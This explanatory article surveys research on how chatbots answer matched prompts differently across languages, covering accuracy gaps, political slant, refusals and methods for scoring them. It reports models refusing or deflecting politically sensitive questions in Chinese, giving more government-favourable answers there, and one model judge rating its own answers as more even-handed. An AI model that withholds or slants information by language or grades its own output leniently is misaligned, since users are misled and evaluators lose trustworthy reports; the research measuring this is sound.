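# Measuring how chatbot answers differ across languages in accuracy, political slant, refusals and cultural bias

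## What can differ when a chatbot is asked in another language

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text how to continue the text a user gives it. Most of these models can answer in dozens of languages, but their answers sometimes differ from one language to another. The same chatbot can give one figure in English and another in Swahili, or criticise a government in one language and decline to discuss it in another. Researchers study these differences with matched prompts, which are versions of the same question in two or more languages. They call the language of the question the prompt language. This is separate from developer origin, the country of the company that built the model, because anyone can ask an American model a question in Chinese.

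### Four ways for two answers to differ

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in English, "Why did the authorities evict migrant workers from the outskirts of Beijing in 2017, and were they right to do it?" The chatbot replies that the city cleared out the workers, that official documents called them the "low-end population", and that the evictions were unjust. This answer and the Chinese ones that follow are invented.

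The Chinese answer might contain a factual error, such as dating the evictions to 2007 or saying that nobody had to leave. Over many questions, such errors create an accuracy gap, the difference in the share of correct answers between two prompt languages.

The Chinese answer might instead get the year and the events right but describe the clearance as a necessary step towards a safer city. This is a change in stance, which is whether an answer favours, opposes or is neutral towards its subject. One changed stance may be due to chance, but a systematic lean across many answers is a slant.

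The chatbot might also reply in Chinese that it cannot discuss the topic. This is a refusal, an answer that openly declines the request. A deflection leaves out or changes what the user asked without openly declining, which makes it harder to spot. For example, the chatbot might write three fluent paragraphs on Beijing's development plans and never mention the evictions.

The user might then ask, "What should a family in that position do?" In English, the chatbot might suggest a lawyer and a local newspaper; in Chinese, it might suggest relatives from the home village and the neighbourhood committee. Both answers are accurate and neutral on the evictions, but they rest on different cultural assumptions, or ideas of what is normal or proper, here about whom people turn to for help.

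A good result on one of these outcomes is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Cross-language consistency, for example, is the share of questions to which a model gives the same answer in every language tested, right or wrong. A chatbot that dates the evictions to 2007 in both languages is consistent but wrong. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) lists "always wrong" among the possible results of asking one factual question in many languages. A model can also be equally accurate in two languages but inconsistent. If it answers 70 of 100 questions correctly in English and 70 in Chinese, its accuracy gap is zero. But if it misses a different 30 in each language, it gives the same answer to only 40 of the 100, so its consistency is 40%.

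An accurate answer can still be politically slanted if the true details it includes favor one side. Refusals complicate measurements of both accuracy and slant. For example, a model that refuses the hardest questions in Chinese makes fewer errors in that language, but whether it scores better or worse depends on how the researcher counts refusals.

### The first comparisons

Research on political differences began before chatbots, with the text that language software learns from. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two programs trained in the same way, one on a censored Chinese encyclopedia and the other on an uncensored one, and found different associations with words such as "democracy". After ChatGPT appeared, Fujimoto and Takemoto (2023), in *Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, gave it political orientation tests and concluded that the language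 of the test may induce bias. Zhou and Zhang (2023) made the most detailed early comparison in *Red AI?*, asking GPT-3.5 717 questions in English and in simplified Chinese. There were 266 questions about China and 267 about the United States, mostly drawn from the human rights reports that each government publishes about the other, and 184 about natural science. Zhou and Zhang compared the answers by hand and found that the two languages agreed on 85.3% of the science questions, 83.1% of the American ones and 72.6% of the Chinese ones. Of the 73 mismatches about China, 40 were contradictory facts, 20 were opposite stances and 13 were refusals, usually indirect. For example, when asked whether children with a rural household registration (*hukou*) can attend urban state schools, GPT-3.5 affirmed equal rights in Chinese but described exclusion in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable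 to China in 58 of the 73 pairs. GPT-4 showed the same pattern. The final version of the study appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

### Where a language difference can enter

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage offers its own openings.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer collects a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and cuts it into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the right token a little more likely. This repeats over trillions of tokens. All languages share one set of parameters. In 2025, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese activated the same core features inside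 its models, and that larger models shared more of these features across languages.

Languages do not contribute equally to a model's training text, and developers rarely publish the proportions. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two adequately described the language mix. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, therefore estimated the mix by having each model generate 100,000 passages with no prompt and identifying the language of each passage. Their method assumes that the languages in a model's unprompted text reflect those in its training text.

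| Text | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (public web archive) | 43.0% | 4.1% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, US) | 92.3% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 (Google, US) | 74.9% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba, China) | 73.4% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

For Llama 2, whose developer published the mix, the estimated ranking of languages correlated with the true one at 0.77 to 0.80, which supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a developer's report on a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, is consistent with these estimates and puts multilingual data at 4% of the pre-training text. The developers also noticed that lower-quality text in languages such as Arabic and Japanese could worsen the model's results in English and Chinese, which gives a developer a reason to keep the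 multilingual share small.

Scarce text in a language matters more because models often can't recall in one language a fact they learned in another. In a study of the open model OLMo-7B, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), recall depended mainly on how often a fact appeared in the training text, with some transfer from English for rarer facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tested transfer more directly by removing all Persian text about certain entities from the training data, so that the model could have learned about them only in English, and then asking about them in Persian. The transfer score was 39.9%, against a floor of 26.0%, so some knowledge transferred but most did not. Earlier work that *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) draws on identifies a shared script, which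 English and Chinese lack, as the main predictor of whether a fact transfers.

Takase and Honda found that models' scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the amount of training on Japanese text, while their scores on school mathematics and similar tests in Japanese rose with the total amount of training.

The content of a model's training text matters as much as the amount. Yang and Roberts studied Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia that was attractive as training material because it had 16 times as many entries as Chinese Wikipedia. Its editors must register under their real names, and on sensitive pages they may cite only government media. Yang and Roberts built headline classifiers on word associations from each encyclopedia, and the two sets of associations led the classifiers to rate headlines on elections, freedom and the Communist Party differently as positive or negative.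 Both encyclopedias are in Chinese, so the language itself could not have caused the difference. Text from state-run media can also reach a model through its training data.

After pre-training, the developer turns the text predictor into an assistant through post-training. The model trains on sample conversations. Then people, or other models, grade its answers, and further training makes highly graded answers more likely. During this stage, the model learns to decline some requests and to adopt a certain tone on politics. If most of the samples are in English, what it learns may carry over only partly to a language such as Thai. Developers can also use post-training to narrow the gaps between languages. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with a reward pooled across languages and saw signs that the models' internal processing became less specialised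 by language.

National rules also affect post-training. China's 2023 regulations on generative AI require models to uphold "Socialist Core Values" (*Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, 2025). *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave stock nationalistic replies to questions about Tiananmen Square and similar topics, but generally answered questions unrelated to China reasonably and factually. Such uniform replies seem more likely to come from deliberate adjustment than from patterns in web text. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) found more refusals in Chinese than in English across all the models they tested, but the difference between Chinese and foreign developers' models was larger.

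It is still risky to infer from a model's answers which stage of training caused a difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how 17 models answered ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese and only one in English, the opposite of what one would expect from training on censored Chinese text. The paper interprets this as a sign that developers tuned the English answers for foreign readers. That is possible, but the other two Chinese models it names, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5, differed between languages by only one question, and no pattern of passes and failures can establish what a developer intended.

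The last stage is the product, in which the company gives the model standing instructions that the user does not see, adds filters that block certain questions or answers, and often connects a web search. A filter built around English phrases may miss the same phrase in Ukrainian, or a clumsy one may block harmless questions. A search in Russian returns Russian pages, which the model then summarises. *In Generative AI we Trust* (2023) tested political claims in English, Russian and Ukrainian and gave an early sign that products differ. Both ChatGPT and Microsoft's search-connected Bing Chat were less accurate outside English, but Bing Chat also answered less often. Zhou and Zhang avoided this layer by querying GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface for programmers, so their results describe the model, and a person typing the same questions into ChatGPT could have seen different answers.

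### When a difference is a bias

Some differences are only noise, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on two tries. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* notes that this variation is significantly larger in languages with little training text. Other differences are ones a user would want. Someone who asks for the police emergency number in Japanese probably needs 110, while someone who asks in American English needs 911.

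Even a large, systematic gap between languages does not show which language's answers are biased. Judging that requires a separate reference point. Zhou and Zhang also scored the tone of GPT-3.5's political answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). On American problems, the average scores were almost equal, at −0.33 in English and −0.32 in Chinese. On Chinese problems, they were −0.56 in English and −0.16 in Chinese. This gap could mean that the Chinese answers are too lenient, that the English ones are too harsh, or both. Zhou and Zhang suspected that censorship in China and "China threat" rhetoric in the West both contributed.

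The natural standard for judging factual answers is a known fact. Von Rad and colleagues took 60,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and put each into 12 languages. Choosing the standard still needs care. Zhou and Zhang marked a Chinese answer wrong for saying China has two time zones, because the country has one official time. But many people in Xinjiang keep an unofficial local time, which the answer had mentioned.

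Stance has no answer key, so researchers compare it with a balanced answer. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against the same positions and had another model judge whether both sides got equal help. The result depended on which model judged, with the share of pairs rated even-handed ranging from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges. The researchers also tried a reference point that needs no outside judge. In each language, they had the model write a case for a position, a case against it and a neutral text, then measured where the neutral text fell between the two cases. If it is closer to the "for" case in Thai than in English, the model's stance has shifted relative to its own arguments. The method cannot detect a shift that moves all three texts together, and the researchers used only one translation of the prompts in each language.

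The easiest way to assess a refusal is to compare it with the same model's answer in another language. A chatbot that explains the Beijing evictions in English but declines to in Chinese has the information. However, models transfer facts poorly between languages, so a vague Chinese answer may reflect ignorance. Harmless questions help to distinguish withholding from ignorance, and Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive questions.

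Measuring a chatbot's cultural assumptions requires comparing its answers with those of a surveyed population, because what counts as normal differs between populations. Researchers make the same kind of comparison for political values. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) compared ChatGPT with the average American and found a mismatch. Choosing the population is harder when a study covers several languages. Spanish, for example, is spoken in some twenty countries with different public attitudes, and a model that matches attitudes in Mexico will not match those in Spain.

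The choice of baseline can reverse the reading of a single result. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had three recent models rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the answers averaged −70 in Ukrainian and −45 in Russian. The models favour Ukraine in all 112 languages when measured from the midpoint, but their Russian answers lean towards Moscow when compared with their Ukrainian ones. The differences between languages also roughly match public opinion of Russia in surveys from 35 countries, with a correlation of 0.57. A reader judging by factual accuracy would not want a score of zero, since one of the statements bases Ukraine's claim to Crimea on its internationally recognised borders, which are a matter of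 record.

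## How a cross-language test is written, run and scored

A cross-language test compares a chatbot's answers to matched prompts in two languages. Any unintended difference between the prompts, or in how researchers grade the two sets of answers, can be mistaken for a difference in the chatbot's behavior.

### Choosing the questions

The source of the questions limits what the results can show. To measure censorship, Pan and Xu wrote 145 questions on Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site. Questions like these are good at provoking refusals, but the refusal rate on them doesn't show how often ordinary users get refusals.

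Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, drew their test issues from 13,374 news articles, some from Chinese outlets about the United States and some from American outlets about China. They used software to group the articles by subject, then picked 30 issues about each country. They put each issue into 100 templates for writing tasks, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts. Using news articles keeps the issues topical, but the issues for each country reflect how the other country's press covers it. The China list includes cyber-espionage and the fentanyl trade, and the US list includes gun violence and the plan to annex Greenland.

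Some researchers use questions that people have actually asked. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, took Chinese queries from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests they examined in WildChat were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or work document, and 30% were for information or an opinion. This supports testing chatbots with writing tasks as well as direct questions. For their own test, however, they kept only queries that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, so the sample was not typical of what people ask.

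### Control questions

A good test asks about each country in each language, so it includes questions about Brazil in Chinese and about China in English. Suppose a chatbot's Chinese answers are warmer about every country, perhaps because the Chinese text it learned from is more polite. A warmer Chinese answer about China is then weak evidence that the chatbot favors China in particular. Researchers can measure this general warmth with control questions, on subjects where they expect no political effect, and subtract it.

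In one experiment by Waight and colleagues, nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, and chose the answer more favourable to the subject. They chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, on 191 questions about other subjects. The second result rules out a general tendency for Chinese answers to be more favourable as the main explanation for the first.

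The choice of control countries also affects the result. When the same team had a model judge compare answers about other countries, several models were also warmer in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, so a control set drawn from China's partners would hide part of the effect. Using a rival such as the United States would exaggerate the warmth towards China if Chinese text is unusually harsh about that rival.

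A clean control is hard to find, and the US issues in Lim and Röttger's study are an example. Switching from English to Chinese raised the share of wholly favourable texts by Meta's Llama 3.3 from 7.0% to 16.7% on the China issues and from 10.7% to 15.8% on the US issues. About half of the rise on the China issues could therefore come from a generally more favourable tone in Chinese. But the US issues come from Chinese articles that mention the United States, and they include panda diplomacy and a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, so some of the favourable tone on these issues may be towards China.

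For refusals, the 30 less sensitive questions in Pan and Xu's list serve as controls. Most are about leaders, published laws and well-known history. Pan and Xu chose them by judgement, then checked that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information on them.

### Writing the prompts in two languages

Some material has official translations. The Swiss government, for example, publishes federal laws in German, French and Italian, and all three versions are equally binding. Official wording is consistent, but it can reflect the government's political position, and a researcher who copies it brings that position into the test. Chinese government documents in English, for instance, now call Tibet "Xizang".

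Machine translation is practical for tests in many languages. Amayuelas and colleagues built their prompts from short interchangeable parts, such as a topic, an aspect of it and a word like "supporting" or "opposing". They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate these parts from English into 15 other languages, which left 1,770 short phrases to check instead of thousands of sentences. However, a bad translation of one phrase affects every prompt that uses it.

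Human translators can weigh tone as well as meaning. Lim and Röttger translated their templates and issues by hand, while Pan and Xu wrote their questions in Chinese and then translated them into English. The direction of translation can matter because the original usually reads more naturally than the translation, and stiff wording may affect a chatbot's answers.

Researchers can also write the questions separately in each language, as native speakers would ask them. This is a good way to learn what answers speakers of each language get in practice, but it makes the effect of language hard to isolate because the questions are no longer the same.

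### Chinese scripts and loaded terms

Written Chinese uses simplified characters in mainland China and Singapore, and traditional characters in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. Software can convert one script into the other, but vocabulary also differs, so a converted prompt can still read like a mainland text. The word for "software", for example, is usually *ruanjian* on the mainland and *ruanti* in Taiwan. The two studies with published Chinese prompts, by Pan and Xu and by Lim and Röttger, used simplified characters, so their results may not hold for a user in Taipei. Training on one script can also affect answers in the other. When Waight and colleagues trained a small model on Chinese state-scripted news, its answers became more favourable to the government in traditional Chinese too.

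Political names are harder to match than scripts. The following pairs come from Pan and Xu's published list of prompts. The literal meanings are added here.

| Chinese prompt | Literal meaning | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 六四事件 | The June Fourth Incident | The 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre |
| 中国的网络评论员 | China's online commentators | The 50 Cent Party |
| 中国三年困难时期 | China's three years of difficulty | The Great Chinese Famine |
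| 1959年藏区骚乱 | The 1959 disturbances in Tibetan areas | The 1959 Tibetan uprising |
| 中华民国 | The Republic of China | Taiwan |

Both questions in each pair use a common name for the subject, so none of these is a plain translation error, but the English names are mostly more critical of the Chinese government. "50 Cent Party" is a mocking nickname for people paid to post pro-government comments. The two questions in the last pair may even be about different subjects, since a chatbot could reasonably answer the Chinese one with a history of the state that governed the mainland from 1912 to 1949. In another pair, the Chinese question concerns Tibetans who travel to India for the Dalai Lama's teachings, while the English one doesn't mention him.

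These mismatches have little effect on Pan and Xu's main comparison, between Chinese and foreign models, because every model received the same wording. They make the comparison between languages less reliable, though the direction of the bias is unclear. A milder name may produce a milder answer, but "June Fourth" may also be the exact phrase that a Chinese filter is set to detect.

Where no neutral equivalent exists, a researcher can ask about both the "June Fourth Incident" and the "Tiananmen massacre" in English, and about both in Chinese. If the answers change with the name, the wording is responsible. Language is the better explanation if the answers differ between English and Chinese whichever name is used. The researcher can also use a plain description, such as "the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989", although it gives away part of the answer.

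### Checking that the prompts match

Researchers usually check a translated prompt by back-translation. A second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates the prompt back into the first language, and the researcher compares the result with the original. Amayuelas and colleagues used two translation programs for this step and had a separate model score how closely each phrase matched its English source. The model gave 88.9% of the 1,770 phrases the top score.

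Two kinds of check, one comparing wording and one comparing meaning, both still flagged the same 124 phrases. Of these, 94 were words that set the side of the argument, such as "defending" or "questioning". The scoring model marked 29 of the 225 words of this kind as possibly putting the argument on the wrong side, for or against. Human reviewers had not finished examining the flagged phrases, so the number of real errors is unknown.

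Back-translation also flags correct translations as errors. Only 46.2% of the phrases came back word for word from one program and 63.2% from the other, and the mismatches were often correct translations that came back as synonyms ("in favor of" for "supporting"). The check can miss differences in connotation, too. In Lim and Röttger's study, the issue with the largest language difference was "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". The Chinese version is a fair translation and would probably pass the check, but its word for influence, *yingxiangli*, is neutral or even flattering, while "influence campaign" in English suggests covert manipulation. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from the wording.

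The strongest check for translation effects is to repeat the whole test with a second, independent translation, which none of these studies reports doing. Amayuelas and colleagues approximated this by swapping synonyms within a language. On their scale of political position, swapping synonyms moved the result by 0.163, and changing the language moved it by 0.284. The synonym effect is more than half the size of the language effect, so translation can't be ignored.

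### Asking more than once

A chatbot's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time. Lim and Röttger used a temperature of zero and took one answer per prompt, relying on their 100 templates for variety. Pan and Xu used each model's recommended temperature and asked it all 145 questions in each of 100 separate conversations. They shuffled the order each time, which matters because one answer in a conversation can affect the next.

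Testing a topic with many different prompts seems to be more useful than repeating one prompt. Amayuelas and colleagues asked for ten neutral texts for each combination of model, language and topic, using a different prompt for each text. Variation among those ten texts made up 87.3% of all variation in a set of five models. The figure was still 86.8% when they reran the prompts at temperature zero, so nearly all of the variation among the texts came from the wording. Repeating one prompt a hundred times gives a precise result for that prompt but little information about how the chatbot treats the topic.

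Even ten wordings are too few to give a reliable result for one model in one language on one topic. Reliability in that case was 0.398 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.930 for averages over all 11 models. A claim that a particular chatbot leans one way on immigration in Thai therefore needs far more than a handful of prompts.

Researchers must also record which language the model answered in and how they accessed it. Meta's Llama 2 sometimes replied in English to Chinese questions, and Pan and Xu translated those replies into Chinese before comparing them. They sent their questions through APIs, so they could detect only whether individual answers were missing or altered. In manual tests, they also found censorship of whole conversations and user accounts.

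### The win rate

To compare the tone of two answers, a researcher can ask a grader which one is more favourable to the subject. A language's win rate is the share of pairs in which the grader picks the answer from that language. If the languages don't differ in tone, the win rate should be near 50%.

Take an invented test with 100 matched pairs about China and 100 control pairs about other countries. Graders find the Chinese answer more favourable in 68 of the China pairs and 56 of the control pairs. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved a result, is approximately

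p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the win rate and n the number of pairs. For the China pairs this is 0.68 ± 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32/100), or 0.68 ± 0.09.

| Question set | Win rate of the Chinese answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| China (100 pairs) | 68% | 59% to 77% |
| Control (100 pairs) | 56% | 46% to 66% |
| Difference | 12 points | −1 to 25 points |

This test hasn't shown that the chatbot is especially warm towards China in Chinese. Although the whole interval in the first row lies above 50%, the difference from the control set could be zero. That difference is less certain than either of the two win rates, so a study with controls needs more questions. With 400 pairs in each set and the same win rates, the interval for the difference would run from 5 to 19 points.

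The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten answers to one question are not independent evidence, nor are ten graders' votes on one pair. *Model Audit*, which reran Waight and colleagues' test on newer models, used a panel of six model judges to grade answers to 828 prompts. The standard errors, which set the width of the interval, were about 30% larger when the calculation accounted for the correlation between judgements on the same prompt.

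A win rate counts narrow and overwhelming wins equally. A rate near 50% can mean that both answers are balanced or that both are equally slanted. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro had a win rate of only 59% on China because its English answers were already strongly favourable, describing the political system as "whole-process people's democracy". The meaning of a win rate also depends on its unit. Waight and colleagues' 75.3% is an average share of graders' choices, so it doesn't mean that a majority preferred the Chinese answer in three quarters of the pairs.

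### Finding and counting refusals

Researchers must first decide what counts as a refusal. Pan and Xu had people read the answers and identify stock phrases of refusal, then used keywords and a limit of 100 characters to find the rest. A length limit stops a program from counting a full answer that opens with an apology as a refusal. But a hundred characters can hold a short paragraph in Chinese and only one sentence in English, so a single limit would miss wordier English refusals.

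Amayuelas and colleagues searched the opening of each answer for listed refusal phrases in that answer's language, then checked every match by hand, which left 790 refusals. The hand check removes false matches but can't find refusals that use none of the listed phrases. Keyword rules also miss answers that deflect by disputing the question's premise, leaving out key information or inventing something false. Pan and Xu found such answers by grading accuracy separately.

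The next decision is how to count refusals, which can change the conclusion. Suppose the chatbot in the invented test refused 20 of the 100 China questions in Chinese and none in English. In the other 80 pairs, the Chinese answer was more favourable 52 times and the English answer 28 times.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Calculation | Win rate of the Chinese answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
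| Dropped | 52/80 | 65% | 55% to 75% |
| Neutral (half a win each) | (52 + 10)/100 | 62% | 54% to 70% |
| Losses | 52/100 | 52% | 42% to 62% |

The same answers show a clear slant under the first two rules and none under the third. A researcher who believes that refusing to answer protects the government could even count the refusals as wins, which would make the win rate 72%.

This problem affected the audits of Chinese and English answers. In Waight and colleagues' original procedure, the judge saw refusals along with the other answers, and a refusal usually lost to a real answer. *Model Audit* instead drops a question if the model refused it in either language, which removes 22.5% of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 23.8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is reasonable for a measure of tone, but the dropped questions aren't a random sample. Many of the refusals were about leaders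 of countries other than China, so the rule can reduce the number of questions that would serve as controls.

Researchers comparing several models must also choose whether one model's refusal excludes only that model's result or every model's. Amayuelas and colleagues first dropped only the combinations of model, language and topic in which that model had refused, which removed 335 of 2,464. They then tried dropping a language-topic pair for all 11 models if any of them had refused. This compares every model on the same material but left only 704 combinations.

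The safest practice is to report each language's refusal rate separately and calculate the win rate under more than one scoring rule, so readers can see whether the result depends on the rule.

### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of comparing answers in pairs, a researcher can give each one a stance label and compare the mix of labels between languages. Lim and Röttger used six: only favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, only critical and refusal. They measured the distance between two such mixes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

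JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2.

Here pᵢ is the share of English answers with label i, qᵢ is the share of Chinese answers with that label, and mᵢ is the average of the two. A label with a share of zero in one language adds nothing to that language's sum. The result is 0 when the two languages have identical shares for every label and 1 when they have no label in common.

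In an invented example with three labels, the mixes are:

| | Favourable | Neutral | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (P) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Chinese (Q) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average (M) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The neutral shares are equal, so that label contributes log₂(1) = 0. The English sum is 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.2) = −0.117 + 0.175 = 0.058. The Chinese sum is 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.2) = 0.166 − 0.100 = 0.066. Half of each gives a divergence of 0.062. This number looks tiny even though one answer in five has moved from critical to favourable, a change that a reader would probably notice.

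Published values are hard to compare without the exact formula. The same example comes to 0.043 with natural logarithms instead of base 2, and some software returns the square root, which is 0.25 for the base-2 value. Lim and Röttger don't state which logarithm they used, so their values are safer for ranking issues within the study than for comparison with other work.

The divergence also doesn't show which language is more favourable. Swapping the English and Chinese rows gives the same 0.062, so the researcher must check the shares. The measure also ignores the order of the labels, so a shift from "only favourable" to "mostly favourable" counts as much as an equal shift to "only critical". Chance alone raises it above zero, by about 0.007 on average for two samples of 100 answers with three common labels.

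Including refusals as a label keeps them in the results, but it combines differences in refusal and differences in stance in one number. On Chinese foreign surveillance, the models in Lim and Röttger's study refused 3% of the English prompts and 19% of the Chinese ones, so part of the divergence on that issue comes from refusals.

### Human raters and model judges

People can grade only a small part of a large test, so most studies use them to check the grades given by a model. Lim and Röttger drew 500 answers at random, 250 in each language. Two trained annotators labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators were students from Singapore and mainland China and were native speakers. They were told to follow detailed rules and set aside their own opinions.

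Krippendorff's alpha measures how far such labels agree beyond chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotators reached 0.772 in English and 0.761 in Chinese. These are good values for a judgement of this kind, and their closeness suggests the labels were about equally clear in both languages. They don't rule out a shared bias, because two people with similar backgrounds can make the same mistake.

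Lim and Röttger then compared six candidate judges with the human labels. For each label, the F1 score combines precision (the share of answers given the label that deserved it) with recall (the share of answers deserving the label that received it). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average F1 across the six labels, at 0.813. The average counts rare labels as much as common ones, so this doesn't mean that 81.3% of its labels were correct. Refusals made up roughly 1% of English answers in the full test, so a random sample of 250 would contain only two or three, and each could move the average noticeably.

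A judge that makes more mistakes in one language can create a gap between languages or hide a real one. Among the candidate judges, Gemini scored almost the same in English (0.809) and Chinese (0.802), although the English confidence interval runs from 0.669 to 0.891. xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 0.751 in English to 0.669 in Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen3 rose from 0.708 to 0.764. A study that validates its judge only in English would miss these differences.

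Agreement was lower (alpha 0.60) in Amayuelas and colleagues' study, where two people rated English texts on a five-point scale from opposition to support. They chose the same point for 62.1% of the texts and were within one point for 89.5%, so most disagreements were about degree. These ratings tested the study's measure of neutral texts, but no human panel checked its even-handedness grades.

Of the three model judges that gave those grades, Gemini 3 Flash rated the fewest pairs even-handed (85.9%) and GPT-5.4 mini the most (97.2%). The researchers examined 12 of the pairs on which these two disagreed and agreed with Gemini on 11. In those 11, the chatbot had typically argued one side as asked but rebutted or disclaimed the other, and the GPT judge had accepted any substantial text as help. Twelve pairs are too few to establish the true rate. The third judge, Cohere's Command A, rated its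 own answers 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two judges did, and it appeared to apply a separate scale for refusals in reverse.

Such differences make a single judge's percentage a poor measure of absolute bias. Comparisons between topics or languages can be more reliable if the judge's errors are similar in each. To reduce these errors, *Model Audit* uses judges from several companies and randomises the order of the two answers, because a judge may favour whichever comes first. Waight and colleagues used a random sample of human labels to correct their model judge's estimates, which changed the results little.

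### Grading answers in translation

A grader who sees one answer in English and one in Chinese may expect the Chinese one to be more favorable to the Chinese government. Waight and colleagues translated the answers in both directions to hide which language each was originally written in. Each question produced two pairs, one with both answers in English and one with both in Chinese. Human graders saw one pair, chosen at random, and the model judge graded both pairs.

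However, translation can lose some of the evidence. A translation program may remove sarcasm, soften criticism or drop the difference between respectful and plain forms. It also has to choose among loaded terms. If a Chinese answer mentions 六四事件, the literal "June Fourth Incident" can sound evasive in English, although the phrase is ordinary in Chinese. "Tiananmen massacre" adds a judgement that the answer didn't make. With either term, the grader is partly scoring the translation. Awkward phrasing can also reveal which answer was translated, so that the grading is no longer blind.

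Translating in both directions spreads the disadvantage of awkward prose over both languages, but it doesn't remove consistent errors, such as a translation program softening criticism written in Chinese more than criticism written in English. In a later test on the languages of 37 countries, Waight and colleagues showed the judge the answers in different languages and found that the overall pattern held.

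The alternative is to grade every answer in its original language, as Lim and Röttger did with separate English and Chinese instructions for the judge. Amayuelas and colleagues also left the answers untranslated but gave their judge English instructions throughout. Grading untranslated answers preserves their tone and wording, but the judge must apply one standard in two languages. If the judge rates an official phrase as neutral in Chinese because it is common there, but as favourable in English because it is rare, the scores will understate the slant of the Chinese answers. A researcher can look for this by grading a sample with and without translation and checking whether the gap between the languages changes.

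## Factual accuracy on the same questions in different languages

Factual questions avoid much of the trouble with graders, because researchers set the right answer before the test. If a chatbot names the right author of *Don Quixote* in English but the wrong one in Bengali, a grader can mark the error without judging tone. The difficulty is in writing questions that ask the same thing in every language and have a single right answer.

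### Building a parallel question set

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a property and an object, such as (*Don Quixote*, author, Miguel de Cervantes). Each entry has one identification number for all languages and names, called labels, in different languages. Researchers can therefore use one triple to ask the same question in Spanish, Japanese and Swahili.

Von Rad and colleagues built the PolyFact question set from 22 kinds of fact, including places of death and official languages, and collected labels in 12 languages. They gave each fact three wrong answers of the same kind. Google's Gemma 3 then wrote a multiple-choice question for each fact in every language, and the researchers discarded a fact if Gemma failed to write its question in even one language. Of 100,113 candidate facts, 58,807 passed the checks that followed.

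Some of the discarded facts had no single right answer. In a sample, 35% of the questions about a work's country of origin were ambiguous, as were 25% of those about genre. Others had wrong labels. Among 7,708 labels that looked risky, 3.6% were wrong, and the rate was highest in Swahili (6.9%). These errors usually occurred because a translation program had treated a proper name as an ordinary word.

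The wrong answers also made it possible to guess the correct ones without reading the question. A program that picked whichever option was most often the correct answer to other questions in the set scored 70%, compared with 25% for random guessing. This method works equally well in every language, so a model that learned it would have looked far more consistent across languages than it was. After the researchers chose new wrong answers, the program scored 29%.

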